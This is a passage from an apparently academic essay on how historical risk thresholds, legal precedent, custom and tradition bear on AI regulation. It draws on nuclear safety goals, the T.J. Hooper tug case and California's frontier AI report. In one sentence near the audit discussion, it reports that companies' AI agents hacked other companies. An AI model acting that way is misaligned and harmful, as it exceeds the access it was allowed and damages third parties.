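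Bootstrapping also treats a risk as something that people accept or reject by itself. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, an article that shares the book's title, argues that people always choose between courses of action, and the risks come with them. A driver might take an extra risk to pass a slow car, and on another night wait until well after the bars have closed to drive home. These choices reveal no single level of acceptable risk, because the benefits and alternatives differed. When the US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed the risks that Americans face and the standards that various institutions applied, it reported that "No fixed level of risk could be identified as acceptable" in every case.

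Fischhoff proposes that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He gives the example of two people who live beside a factory. A middle-aged employee has moved there for the cheap housing and the short commute. A child lives next door because the parents could not afford to leave when the factory opened. They face the same risk and would look identical in Starr's statistics, but only the employee gets a benefit in return.

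In *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1991) identifies a dilemma about consent. Imposing a serious risk on people seems legitimate only if they agree to it, but the people best able to give free and informed consent usually refuse because they have better options. Those who agree often know less or need the money more. If she is right, the high accident rates that miners accepted in Starr's data may reflect the other jobs available in a mining town more than how much the miners valued their lives.

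### Past choices as evidence

These criticisms are strong against treating past risk levels as a standard, but much weaker against treating past choices as evidence of what people value. A miner who turns down a better-paid job in a more dangerous pit gives up real money, which people answering a questionnaire don't have to do. Economists have improved on Starr's use of wages by comparing workers with similar education, experience and types of work who face different dangers. Suppose such workers get an extra $1,000 a year for an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Ten thousand of them would together receive $10 million for one expected death, and economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. American agencies use such figures to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

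Starr's point about trial and error is also stronger than his curves. If a level of risk has survived decades of complaints, lawsuits and new rules, that is some evidence that people tolerate it, because they probably would have changed it if they had found it intolerable and had been able to. This argument is reasonable for car travel but bad for asbestos, because workers typically fell ill decades after they had breathed the dust, too late for the feedback to correct anything.

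The defence therefore needs the value premise that what people want for themselves should count in policy. It must also be true that people knew the risk, had tolerable alternatives, bore the risk themselves and still want the same things. Most people would accept the premise, but whether the other conditions hold varies from case to case, and the records Starr used do not show it. Otway and Cohen pointed out, for example, that statistics record how dangerous an activity was, but not how dangerous people thought it was when they chose it.

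The condition about who bears the risk is the hardest to meet for AI. Millions of people choose to use chatbots, which is some evidence that they think the benefits outweigh the risks to themselves, but not that anyone has accepted the risk of a stranger using a model to help make a biological weapon. In Starr's terms, that risk is involuntary, because people cannot avoid it by choosing not to use chatbots.

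### Numbers for nuclear power

Nuclear engineers have proposed many risk thresholds. In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) suggested an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year per million people, because people normally accept that level of risk in routine living. Designers would aim for a much lower target, which the abstract gives as 10⁻⁸ ("0.1 deaths/yr/million") and describes as about one-hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards.

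These figures do not agree. A risk of 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 deaths a year per million people, and 0.1 per million is 10⁻⁷. The description in terms of natural hazards fits 10⁻⁸ better, since lightning, floods and storms kill very roughly one American in a million each year. The tenfold error has lasted more than forty years. Khlaaf and West (2025) quote it in a footnote to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper on military AI from the AI Now Institute, and it appears again in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of its safety goals, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). For ten million people exposed at the target level, 10⁻⁷ means one death a year and 10⁻⁸ means one every ten years.

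Other people were proposing numerical limits at the same time, and Solomon and Nelson (1982) collected about 90 criteria in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, a RAND Corporation study. The proposed limits on the chance of a core melt ran from 5 in 10 million to 4.5 in 1,000 per reactor each year, so reactors already running would have passed some and failed others. For the risk of death to someone living next to a reactor, the proposals ran from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000 a year. Solomon and Nelson found that criteria that differed by orders of magnitude could have "equally plausible justifications".

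Like Starr's, several of these proposals started from risks that people already live with, but they set very different targets. Mitra and colleagues took 1 percent of the death rate of ten-year-old white girls, the lowest of any group, and got 10⁻⁶. Maxey used the variation in natural background radiation across the country, which comes to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Starr's target, which Solomon and Nelson read as 10⁻⁸, is 2,000 times stricter than Maxey's. All three could be right about the facts. History contains many levels of risk, and someone has to decide which one a reactor should resemble and what fraction of it to allow.

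The commission eventually made that decision for American reactors. An advisory committee drew up trial goals in 1980 and called setting the criteria a "predominantly social and political task". The commission held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, published a draft for public comment in 1982, and adopted revised goals for a two-year evaluation in 1983. The general aim was that nobody should bear a significant additional risk from a nuclear plant. For people living within a mile of a plant, the commission took this to mean that the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans each year, so the limit was roughly 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or fifty times Starr's target of 10⁻⁸.

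The commission used the accident statistics in the calculation, but the 0.1 percent was its own judgement of what "significant" should mean.

### Do established thresholds bind AI developers?

Khlaaf and West argue that AI systems used in defence and in safety-critical infrastructure must meet "established risk thresholds", like any other system. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of replacing these thresholds with vague tests of a model's capabilities, and of excusing the change by citing an arms race with China. They also say that governments have not yet agreed on acceptable risks for AI, and that citizens, legislatures and courts should decide these through democratic deliberation.

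These demands are in tension. If the established numbers already bind AI developers, there is less left to deliberate about, and if the public still has to decide, the old numbers are only a starting point. The two are easiest to reconcile when an AI system takes over a job that already has a threshold. Engineers grade safety equipment by how often it fails when needed. At the strictest of four levels, a system such as an emergency shutdown may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If a company wanted to run a reactor's shutdown system with a neural network, letting it fail more often would need some justification, because a failure would be just as deadly for the neighbours, and similar harms to similar people call for similar protection. This argument does not depend on how old the threshold is.

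An established safety number may rest on past accident rates and a value judgment, as it does in aviation. Certification rules for large aircraft require that each catastrophic system failure happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. European and American guidance derives this limit from history. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. The engineers then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this kind, which is an arbitrary number according to the European guidance, and divided the rate by a hundred. The value premise was that new aircraft should be no more dangerous than old ones. That premise was sensible for an industry whose customers kept flying, but it gives no figure for a technology with no comparable accident record.

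British nuclear regulators set a basic level and a stricter objective for the risk from accidents at a site. For the yearly risk of death to any person outside the site, the basic level is 1 in 10,000 and the objective is 1 in a million. For an accident that kills a hundred people or more, they are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. To apply the second pair to AI, on the grounds that a hundred deaths are equally bad whatever causes them, a regulator would have to decide whether the limit covers each product, each model or the whole industry. The nuclear figures are for one site, whereas a general-purpose model may run in thousands of products at once. Khlaaf and West themselves insist that nobody can assess the safety of a system apart from a particular use, which makes it harder to apply a single number to AI.

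Deliberation gives a risk threshold a better claim to authority than age does, but the American record is less democratic than Khlaaf and West suggest. They write that the country's thresholds were largely set through broad deliberation involving elected representatives, regulators and experts. For nuclear power, Congress required "adequate protection" and left its meaning to an appointed commission, which did consult the public. The example of a threshold in their footnote is Starr's 1981 proposal, which was one engineer's suggestion, and the commission did not adopt its numbers.

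Even a perfectly democratic process would not make a threshold correct by definition. Whether the limit a legislature chose is a good one would still be an open question in Moore's sense. A fair process can, however, give a government the right to enforce one number on people who would have preferred another. Engineers and AI companies cannot acquire that right by being good at estimating risks. Starr similarly thought, as Khlaaf and West report, that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. But a process from the 1980s gave people a say about reactors, and most of the people AI will affect had no part in it.

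*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the choice of criteria in the planning stage, before anyone identifies or measures the risks. The order matters because a developer who picks the threshold after seeing the test results can pick one that the model passes.

Many AI developers avoid an absolute threshold by looking at marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. If a would-be poisoner could get the same information from a search engine or a rival's model, the model's marginal risk is close to zero, however dangerous the information. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax some of its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

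This approach makes sense for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because withholding the model prevents only the harm it would have added. As a standard for a whole industry, however, it shares bootstrapping's flaw of taking the present level of risk as given. Suppose that ten companies in turn each release a model that raises the existing risk of some disaster by 10 percent. Each company can call its own contribution small, but the risk ends up about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), without anyone having asked whether the total is acceptable.

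## Precedent, custom and tradition as sources of obligation

The past sometimes seems to create obligations as well as supply evidence. A judge may have to follow an earlier ruling even if it was a mistake, and a ship's captain who ignores what other captains do in a storm needs a good excuse. People who want AI policy to follow the past appeal to consistency with older laws, the standards of a profession, the customs of an industry, or the wisdom of institutions that have lasted.

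### Consistency with older laws

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. The argument from consistency extends that rule to AI:

1. New drugs need a regulator's approval before sale.
2. Advanced AI models are like new drugs in every respect that matters to the rule.
3. Governments ought to treat like cases alike.
4. So governments ought to require approval for advanced AI models.

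This argument is not valid. A government could also treat the two alike by abolishing drug approval, and someone who thinks approval causes more deaths through delay than it prevents might accept the first three claims and recommend abolishing it. The conclusion follows only with the further premise that governments ought to keep approving drugs before sale. That is a value premise, and the existence of the rule does not establish it.

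The demand for consistency also applies to parts of an older regime that its admirers may not want. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw lessons for AI from nuclear power. They note that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it, and they welcome the cap as a way to reward companies for adopting strict safety standards. Anyone who wants licences for AI developers because reactors need licences has to say whether AI developers should get a cap on damages too.

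Binding precedent is stricter than this kind of consistency, but it applies to far fewer cases. A lower court has to follow a higher court's ruling on the same point of law, even if the judge thinks the ruling was wrong. This makes the law predictable and keeps the outcome of a case from depending on which judge hears it. No such rule requires Congress to regulate AI as it regulates drugs. People who call drug approval a "precedent" for AI are drawing an analogy, which nobody has to follow unless the reasons behind it are good.

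The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that legislatures also have a duty to be consistent. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he imagined a legislature divided over strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm even if it was not careless. The legislature could compromise by imposing strict liability on makers of cars but not on makers of washing machines. Most people would object to that compromise, even if they could accept either uniform rule. Dworkin explained this objection by arguing that a government ought to act on one coherent set of principles.

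If Dworkin is right, a legislator who supports requiring approval for drugs but not for AI ought to be able to name a relevant difference. One may well be that a company can test a drug on patients who have the disease it is supposed to treat, whereas people use the same AI model for thousands of purposes. A government that gave this reason would be treating the two differently on principle.

Kierans and colleagues find a similar split among writers on AI liability. Some would apply the controls of older safety-critical industries to AI with only minor changes. Others would match each kind of liability to the kind of harm it handles best. The second approach fits Dworkin's principle better because it keeps the reasons behind the older rules but lets the rules differ.

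### The duties of a sea captain

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that some facts about people already imply duties. In an example he borrowed from Arthur Prior, if a man is a sea captain, it follows that he ought to do whatever a sea captain ought to do. MacIntyre thought this inference works because "sea captain" is a functional concept, like "watch" or "farmer". Understanding what a watch is requires knowing what watches are for, so we can infer that a watch is bad if it keeps terrible time.

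The problem with Prior's inference is that it works for any noun. If a man is a burglar, he ought to do whatever a burglar ought to do, and that may be to stop committing burglary. The inference doesn't establish what a captain ought to do without a further premise about the duties of captains. The meaning of "captain" may already include a duty to protect the ship and everyone aboard, but then calling someone a captain is partly normative, and the argument does not start from a pure "is".

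Some roles are also bad, such as the slave master's in Langton's example. MacIntyre answered that roles belong to a larger account of what a good human life is for, and he accepted that the argument loses its force without one. People who doubt that human life has a purpose can still give a more modest reason for fulfilling the duties of a role. Passengers board a ship because they expect the captain to act like a captain, and people who take a job ought not to betray the trust that comes with it.

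"Safety engineer" has a fairly definite meaning in the older industries. The American code of ethics for professional engineers requires them to put public safety, health and welfare first, and an engineer who approves unsafe plans can lose a licence. AI development has no comparable licence. Even for software in general, the council that writes the American engineering exams dropped its software exam in 2019 because so few people took it.

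AI developers share some methods. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, identifies emerging industry standards for risk analysis, outside auditing and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). *Operational Agency* (2026) treats red-teaming as already the industry's standard of care, and would hold developers to the standard of a prudent expert in their field. But agreeing to run a test is easier than agreeing on which results should stop a release, and having the title "safety engineer" does not help someone make that decision.

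MacIntyre also warned that a practice such as medicine depends on institutions that need money and power, and that these can corrupt it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the hack of Hugging Face, another AI company. Staff may have a professional duty to raise such concerns, but unlike a ship's captain, they usually cannot make the final decision.

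### Two tugs without working radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T. J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the harbour of refuge at Delaware Breakwater around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather. A gale caught them the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank. American judges then had to decide what prudent captains would have done.

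Four other tugs on the same route had taken shelter at the breakwater. Three of their captains testified that they had heard weather reports by radio. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* heard none, because their captains' own radio sets did not work properly. The captain of the *Montrose* admitted that he would certainly have gone in if he had heard the reports. No statute required these tugs to carry radios, so the courts had to decide whether their owner had a duty to supply them anyway.

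In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge's ruling, Coxe (1931) concluded that tug owners had a duty to supply working radios because radio use amounted "almost to a universal practice". Coxe relied on a captain's testimony that 90 percent of the tugs on the coast had radios. This complicates the usual version of the story, repeated by Kierans and colleagues, in which tugs commonly sailed without radios and the court still found these two at fault.

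On appeal, in *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) reached the same result for a different reason. He found no general custom among owners of supplying radios, since only one company equipped its own tugs and many of the other radios belonged to the captains, but he still held the tugs at fault. He wrote that reasonable practice is usually common practice, but that common practice is "never its measure", because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave a slow tug towing half a mile of barges weather warnings it could not get any other way.

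Hand therefore treated custom as evidence of what careful people do, but the court still had to judge whether that was careful enough. In 1947 he put that judgement into a formula, which *Operational Agency* applies to AI developers. An owner is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < PL. Suppose a radio costs $100 a year and lowers the yearly chance of losing a $50,000 barge by one percentage point. It prevents an average loss of $500 a year, so the owner ought to buy it. If it lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, it prevents an average loss of $50, and the owner can do without it. The formula rests on the value premise that people ought to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

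Hand could have decided the case without his famous remark about lagging trades, because he had found "no custom at all" on radios. Some tugs had them and some did not. He added that when some owners think a device necessary, a court can at least say "that they were right". This is a poor argument by itself, because some owners also buy useless devices. It works here because Hand knew that radios were cheap and because the captains who received the weather reports had stayed out of the gale.

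The legal scholar Richard Epstein studied the theory and history of custom in accident law in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992), and he still defends custom for a wide range of accident and contract cases in *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*. Deferring to custom makes most sense when the people at risk can bargain with the people who create the risk. Coal merchants who wanted radios could have offered to pay more for a tug that had one, and merchants and tug owners both knew more about towing than a judge did. The same reasoning does not cover strangers such as Hugging Face, which had no chance to negotiate the precautions that OpenAI took before the hack.

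### Outside auditors for AI companies

A custom of outside auditing may now be forming in AI. In 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with independent experts (Biden-Harris Administration, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is more detailed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports.

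The deadlines came later. According to a Reuters report of 4 December, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

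President Donald Trump called the voluntary AI safety agreement "morally binding", although it sets no penalty for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). His description is fair for the six companies that publicly agreed to it, because promises create obligations whether or not anyone can enforce them. But a promise binds only those who make it, so if other developers also ought to hire an auditor, it must be for some other reason.

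Custom could become part of that reason in court. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes liability for harm as America's default way of governing the most advanced AI, and Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have legal force through negligence law. After an accident, a victim's lawyer could ask why the seventh developer had no auditor when six competitors did. Under Hand's rule, the developer could reply that an audit would not have prevented enough harm to justify its cost. The same rule means that one of the six could not clear itself just by showing that it had hired the same sort of auditor as the others.

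So far there are six promises and no record of audits under them. The promises are also weaker evidence than the radios were. A tug captain who spends his own money on a radio probably thinks it is useful at sea. The AI companies signed the accord at the White House while the government was under pressure because OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked other companies (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The companies may believe that audits prevent accidents, or hope that promising audits will prevent stricter laws.

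It is also unclear what the auditors will do. Mascellino reports that they are to assess whether a company's controls work. The Straits Times says they are to check whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and in December the White House said they were to monitor "model safety". These are different jobs, since a company could follow all its controls and still have a dangerous model. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independence, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and so has an interest in the answer, but the complaint is fair. The judges in the tug case did not face this problem, because they knew what a working radio was and what it would have picked up that day.

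Hand's reasoning may apply more directly to warnings that developers already have. *Operational Agency* argues that a developer who ignores risks recorded in its own safety logs is in a worse position than the tug owner, who had failed to get the equipment to receive warnings. A court could reach that conclusion about a particular log without first deciding what a good audit is.

### Institutions that have lasted

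The custom in the tug case was a few years old, but other writers give weight to rules because those rules have survived for generations. Edmund Burke, attacking the French revolutionaries in 1790, thought that each person's stock of reason is small and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". The economist Friedrich Hayek later proposed that groups follow different rules, often without knowing why, and that the groups whose rules work well grow or attract imitators. The surviving rules can therefore contain knowledge that no single planner has.

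G. K. Chesterton made a related point in 1929 with a story about a fence across a road. One reformer sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser one replies that the first should go away and think, and may be allowed to destroy the fence after finding out what it was for.

As an argument for keeping an old regulation, the appeal to survival runs roughly as follows:

1. This rule has lasted a long time.
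2. Rules that do more harm than good tend not to last.
3. So this rule probably does more good than harm, even if nobody can say how.
4. Governments ought to keep such rules unless they have good evidence for something better.

The second premise is the weak one, because a harmful rule can last if it suits the people with the power to change it. From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states. It did not license a single new major airline in that time, so the established ones had little reason to object. Airlines that flew only within California, outside the board's control, charged much lower fares for similar distances.

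Judge-made law has the same weakness. Zywicki argues in *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law* that rent-seeking, the use of law to gain money at other people's expense, has distorted the evolution of the common law in recent decades. Hayek himself did not think that a tradition's survival proves its merit. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he compared traditions to cockroaches, which he did not believe have moral value just because they have been around for so long.

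Incumbents can shape AI rules from the start. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting in August 2026 at which the government and leading AI companies agreed on a new voluntary framework for advanced models. The government kept the framework private, and smaller developers were unhappy about it. If the framework is still in force in twenty years, it might be because it prevents accidents, or only because it suits the companies that attended.

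Despite this objection, old rules still deserve some presumption in their favour. As with risks that people have long tolerated, the presumption is strongest when the people the rule burdens could have changed it, and when the conditions it addresses are still much the same. It is also easy to rebut. A reformer who learns that the fence kept in sheep, and that the sheep are long gone, can take it down. Likewise, someone who wants to loosen American nuclear licensing should find out which accidents or fears led to each requirement, and may then have a good case for dropping some of them.

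But Chesterton's fence is an argument against removing a rule before understanding its purpose, not for copying the rule elsewhere. The long survival of drug approval is some reason to keep it for drugs, but not to extend it to AI. Burke's respect for tradition best supports old rules that already apply to AI developers, such as the law of negligence, which courts have been refining since the nineteenth century. Anyone proposing to exempt developers from that law would have to explain what it was for and why it is no longer needed for AI. Burke's argument doesn't support continuing without a special AI regulator, because that arrangement has lasted only a few years in a field that changes every few months.

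## What a case history describes and what it judges

The first two premises of the boiler argument contain only facts, about how often boilers exploded and why that changed. Published case histories usually also include claims that a law failed, that an industry captured its regulator, or that a government missed its chance. A reader who accepts such a history may accept a value judgement along with the facts.

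### Words that describe and evaluate at once

The British philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts like brutality, courage and treachery "thick", meaning that they both describe and evaluate. Someone who calls a king cruel tells us something about what he did and also condemns him for it. Calling his actions "wrong", which is a thin word, would also condemn him but wouldn't tell us much about what they were.

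The word "capture", common in regulatory history, both describes and judges. An industry has captured a regulator when the regulator serves the industry at the public's expense. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), a law-review note on historical lessons for AI, raises the possibility that this happened with the American Meat Inspection Act of 1906. The largest meatpackers opposed federal inspection until Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* ruined public trust in their products. Then they supported it, provided that taxpayers paid for the inspectors, and smaller firms struggled with the remaining costs. Someone could accept all these facts and still deny that it was capture, because they think clean meat was worth a subsidy to big packers. They would disagree with Lindsey about whom the law ought to have served.

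In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that thick concepts such as cruelty undermine any sharp split between facts and values. A historian who writes that a ruler's cruelty provoked a rebellion may be explaining the event correctly, but is also condemning the ruler. Putnam rejected the idea that every statement is either factual or evaluative, though he accepted distinguishing facts from values for particular purposes. He added that scientists, including physicists, rely on values such as simplicity and coherence when they choose between theories.

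Hare replied to arguments of this kind that the two parts can be separated, because "cruel" means something like "causing deep suffering", with a condemnation attached. Putnam thought this description picks out the wrong acts. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not usually cruel. A person can also be very cruel without causing obvious pain, for example by corrupting a gifted young person so that their talent comes to nothing. Putnam concluded that nobody can tell which acts are cruel without taking up the point of view from which cruelty is bad.

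A defender of Hare can improve the description, perhaps by adding that the suffering does the victim no good. People also seem able to apply a thick word without sharing its values. For example, an anthropologist can learn to predict which remarks a community will call blasphemous while seeing nothing wrong with blasphemy. This suggests that the word follows some descriptive pattern, even if nobody can write it down.

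Historians can often avoid the dispute over what counts as "failure" by saying what happened in the case at hand. Lindsey lists the American Steamboat Act of 1838 among the regulations that failed. But the aim stated in its official title was only "better security" for passengers' lives, and Lindsey concedes in a footnote that the act may have been a success by this standard. "The act failed" could mean that steamboats were no safer afterwards, that they were no safer than they would have been without the act, or that they were less safe than Congress should have made them. Historians can check the first claim against accident records, but the second requires estimating what would have happened without the act. The third requires a judgment about how much money and delay a passenger's life was worth.

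Even if Putnam is right that some of these words can't be separated into a description and a value judgment, Hume's law still holds, because a history that contains such words is not a purely descriptive premise. But the value premise is then part of the history, where a reader is less likely to notice it.

### The "missed opportunity" to secure the internet

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required risk assessments and a shutdown capability for the largest AI models. He asked three prominent academics for advice on what to do instead. The final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), draws lessons from the internet, tobacco and energy companies. It endorses no particular bill, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that a narrower bill,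 SB 53, was meant to implement its recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

Engineers designed the early internet for a small community whose members trusted each other. Researchers warned about security, and in 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program, or worm, that compromised 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. The security weaknesses remained when the network became commercial, and by then it was too late to fix the underlying design. Bommasani and colleagues call this a "missed opportunity to secure the internet" and conclude that AI developers and governments should build safety into early designs.

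The phrase "missed opportunity" combines the claims that somebody could have acted, that acting would have made the internet more secure, and that the extra security would have been worth the drawbacks. Only the last is a value judgement. The first two are counterfactuals and need their own evidence.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, reviewed the March 2025 draft and called the history "anachronistic reasoning gone wild". In its view, the working group had taken knowledge from the present and attributed it to people in the 1970s. Both sides rely on dates:

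| Date | Event | Use in the argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974–1976 | A 1976 survey article documents 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000 | Bommasani and colleagues: experts already knew about the problem |
| 1975 | There are no personal computers, and the Bell telephone monopoly is still in place | Internet Governance Project: nobody could have known what to secure |
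| 1981 | Engineers define the Internet Protocol | Internet Governance Project: this came six years after the supposed opportunity |
| 1985 | The National Science Foundation starts to fund a backbone for universities | Internet Governance Project: the network only now begins to open up |
| 1988 | The Morris worm spreads | Bommasani and colleagues: the ignored weaknesses do real damage |
| 2002 | A study describes how many more kinds of users and companies the network now has | Bommasani and colleagues: the flaws are "locked in" |

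The critic is right to dispute one claim by Bommasani and colleagues, that by 1988 researchers had identified the weaknesses "decades earlier in the history of the internet". The 1976 article was about operating systems and came out only twelve years before the worm. According to LLNL, an American national laboratory, the internet itself was less than 20 years old in 1988. Other sources are better evidence of early warnings. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation described the dangers of shared computers in 1967, and in 1973 the engineer Bob Metcalfe warned that outsiders were getting into the ARPANET, the internet's military-funded predecessor, partly because users chose easily guessed passwords. These warnings are evidence that people knew about the danger, but not that they knew how to remove it.

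The critic's weak point is the year 1975, which is a guess at what the draft's authors "seem to believe". The final version gives no date for the opportunity, and a later date is more plausible. On 1 January 1983 the managers of the ARPANET made its computers switch to TCP/IP, the protocols that still carry internet traffic. The network had only a few hundred computers, and the Defense Department, which paid for it, could set conditions without creating a regulator, so someone did have the power to change the design for everyone at once.

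Whether the technology was ready is less clear. According to Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start*, Vint Cerf, one of the protocols' designers, had access in the mid-1970s to cryptographic tools that might have given TCP/IP strong security, but he could not use them because they were part of a classified National Security Agency project. This counts against the claim that there was no opportunity to build in security. However, the obstacle was government secrecy, which a general call for early regulation would not have removed.

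Encryption would not have stopped the Morris worm, which got in through faults in Unix programs, by guessing passwords, and by exploiting trusted connections between some machines. An encrypted network would have delivered it like any other message. So the main example of harm in the California account has little to do with the network design blamed for it there. Researchers at Xerox had also built several worms about ten years earlier, so this was not "the world's first computer worm".

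The figures for the cost of insecurity have a similar problem. Bommasani and colleagues write that the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", and in the next sentence put consumer losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither figure estimates what a better early design would have saved. Much online crime involves persuading people to send money, which also works on a secure network.

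The Internet Governance Project also makes a counterfactual claim, that early control would have produced clumsy technology and protected the telephone companies. Its evidence is OSI, an official international set of network standards that lost to the internet's protocols. OSI shows that an official process can design a network that few people want. But the internet also began as a government project, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would have happened if the government had asked its own engineers for more security. The critic's claim that openness and gradual repair gave us "the best of both worlds" is also a value judgement.

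The March draft said that the suppression of tobacco research led to "suboptimal social outcomes", a phrase that MultiState's *California's Blueprint for Responsible AI Governance* preserves. The final version, from June, names the outcomes, including weaker state laws and expensive litigation, which is an improvement because readers can check them. The critic also quotes "catastrophic event" and "could have been avoided" from the draft's account of the worm. The final version drops both phrases but keeps "missed opportunity" and "decades earlier". The summary of feedback received includes the objection that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco companies were, but not the charge of anachronism.

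This only partly weakens the recommendations. Most of the advice on transparency, which the digital-rights group CDT (2025) praised, rests on the tobacco and energy cases, where companies had internal research that contradicted what they told the public. The advice to act early on design depends more on the internet case, which doesn't support it well enough.

### Hindsight bias

Anachronism is hard to avoid because knowing how a story ended makes that ending seem more likely. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave students a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34 percent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 percent. In a further experiment he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but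 this hardly reduced the effect.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) found a similar effect on judgements of blame. They gave two groups of participants the same evidence about the risk of a flood. One group judged beforehand whether a city should pay for a precaution, and 24 percent thought it should. The other group learned that the flood had happened, and 57 percent thought the city had been negligent to go without the precaution.

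A historian can guard against hindsight by relying on documents from before the outcome, as the California paper does with its article from 1976. But one warning that came true is not enough. The Internet Governance Project claims that people in 1975 would have been wrong about most of the internet's future problems. A fair test would collect the warnings of the time and count how many proved right. If one in fifty did, a government that acted on all of them would have wasted most of its effort.

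Hindsight is a much bigger problem for assigning blame than for learning lessons. Saying that officials missed an opportunity suggests that they should have seen it. But a claim that a certain design would have been safer can be true even if nobody could have known it at the time, and it may still be useful to an engineer today.

### Finding causes in a single case

Bommasani and colleagues say they looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and cite a 1996 book on counterfactuals by the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin. Tetlock and Belkin ask historians to state exactly what would have been different, to change as little of the known past as possible, and to check that the change fits everything they leave in place. "Suppose the internet had been secure" is too vague to meet the first requirement. A historian could meet it by supposing that the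 Defense Department had required every site to enforce strong passwords from 1983, and could then ask whether sites would have obeyed and how far the worm would have spread.

Process tracing is a method for testing such claims within one case. The researcher breaks a proposed cause into steps and looks for the traces that each step would have left. If steamboat inspections prevented explosions by taking weak boilers out of service, there should be records of inspectors condemning boilers. Political scientists call this a hoop test, because failing it seriously weakens an explanation, while passing it proves little. A "smoking gun" is a trace that would be very surprising if the explanation were false, so finding one strongly supports the explanation, while not finding one does little to weaken it. An example would be an owner's letter complaining that he had to replace a boiler only because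 the inspector's test had cracked it.

The strength of such evidence depends on how likely it would be under each explanation. Suppose a historian starts at even odds that inspections worked. She puts the chance of finding condemned boilers in the records at 90 percent if inspections worked and 30 percent if they did not, since inspectors might have condemned boilers that would never have burst. Finding condemned boilers raises her probability that inspections worked to 75 percent (0.45 / 0.60). Finding complete records with no condemned boilers lowers it to about 13 percent (0.05 / 0.40).

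Even if a case history proves that inspections prevented explosions on American rivers, it shows only that government inspections can work, not that they always do. Those inspections may have needed conditions that other industries lack.

### The steamboat laws of 1838, 1852 and 1871

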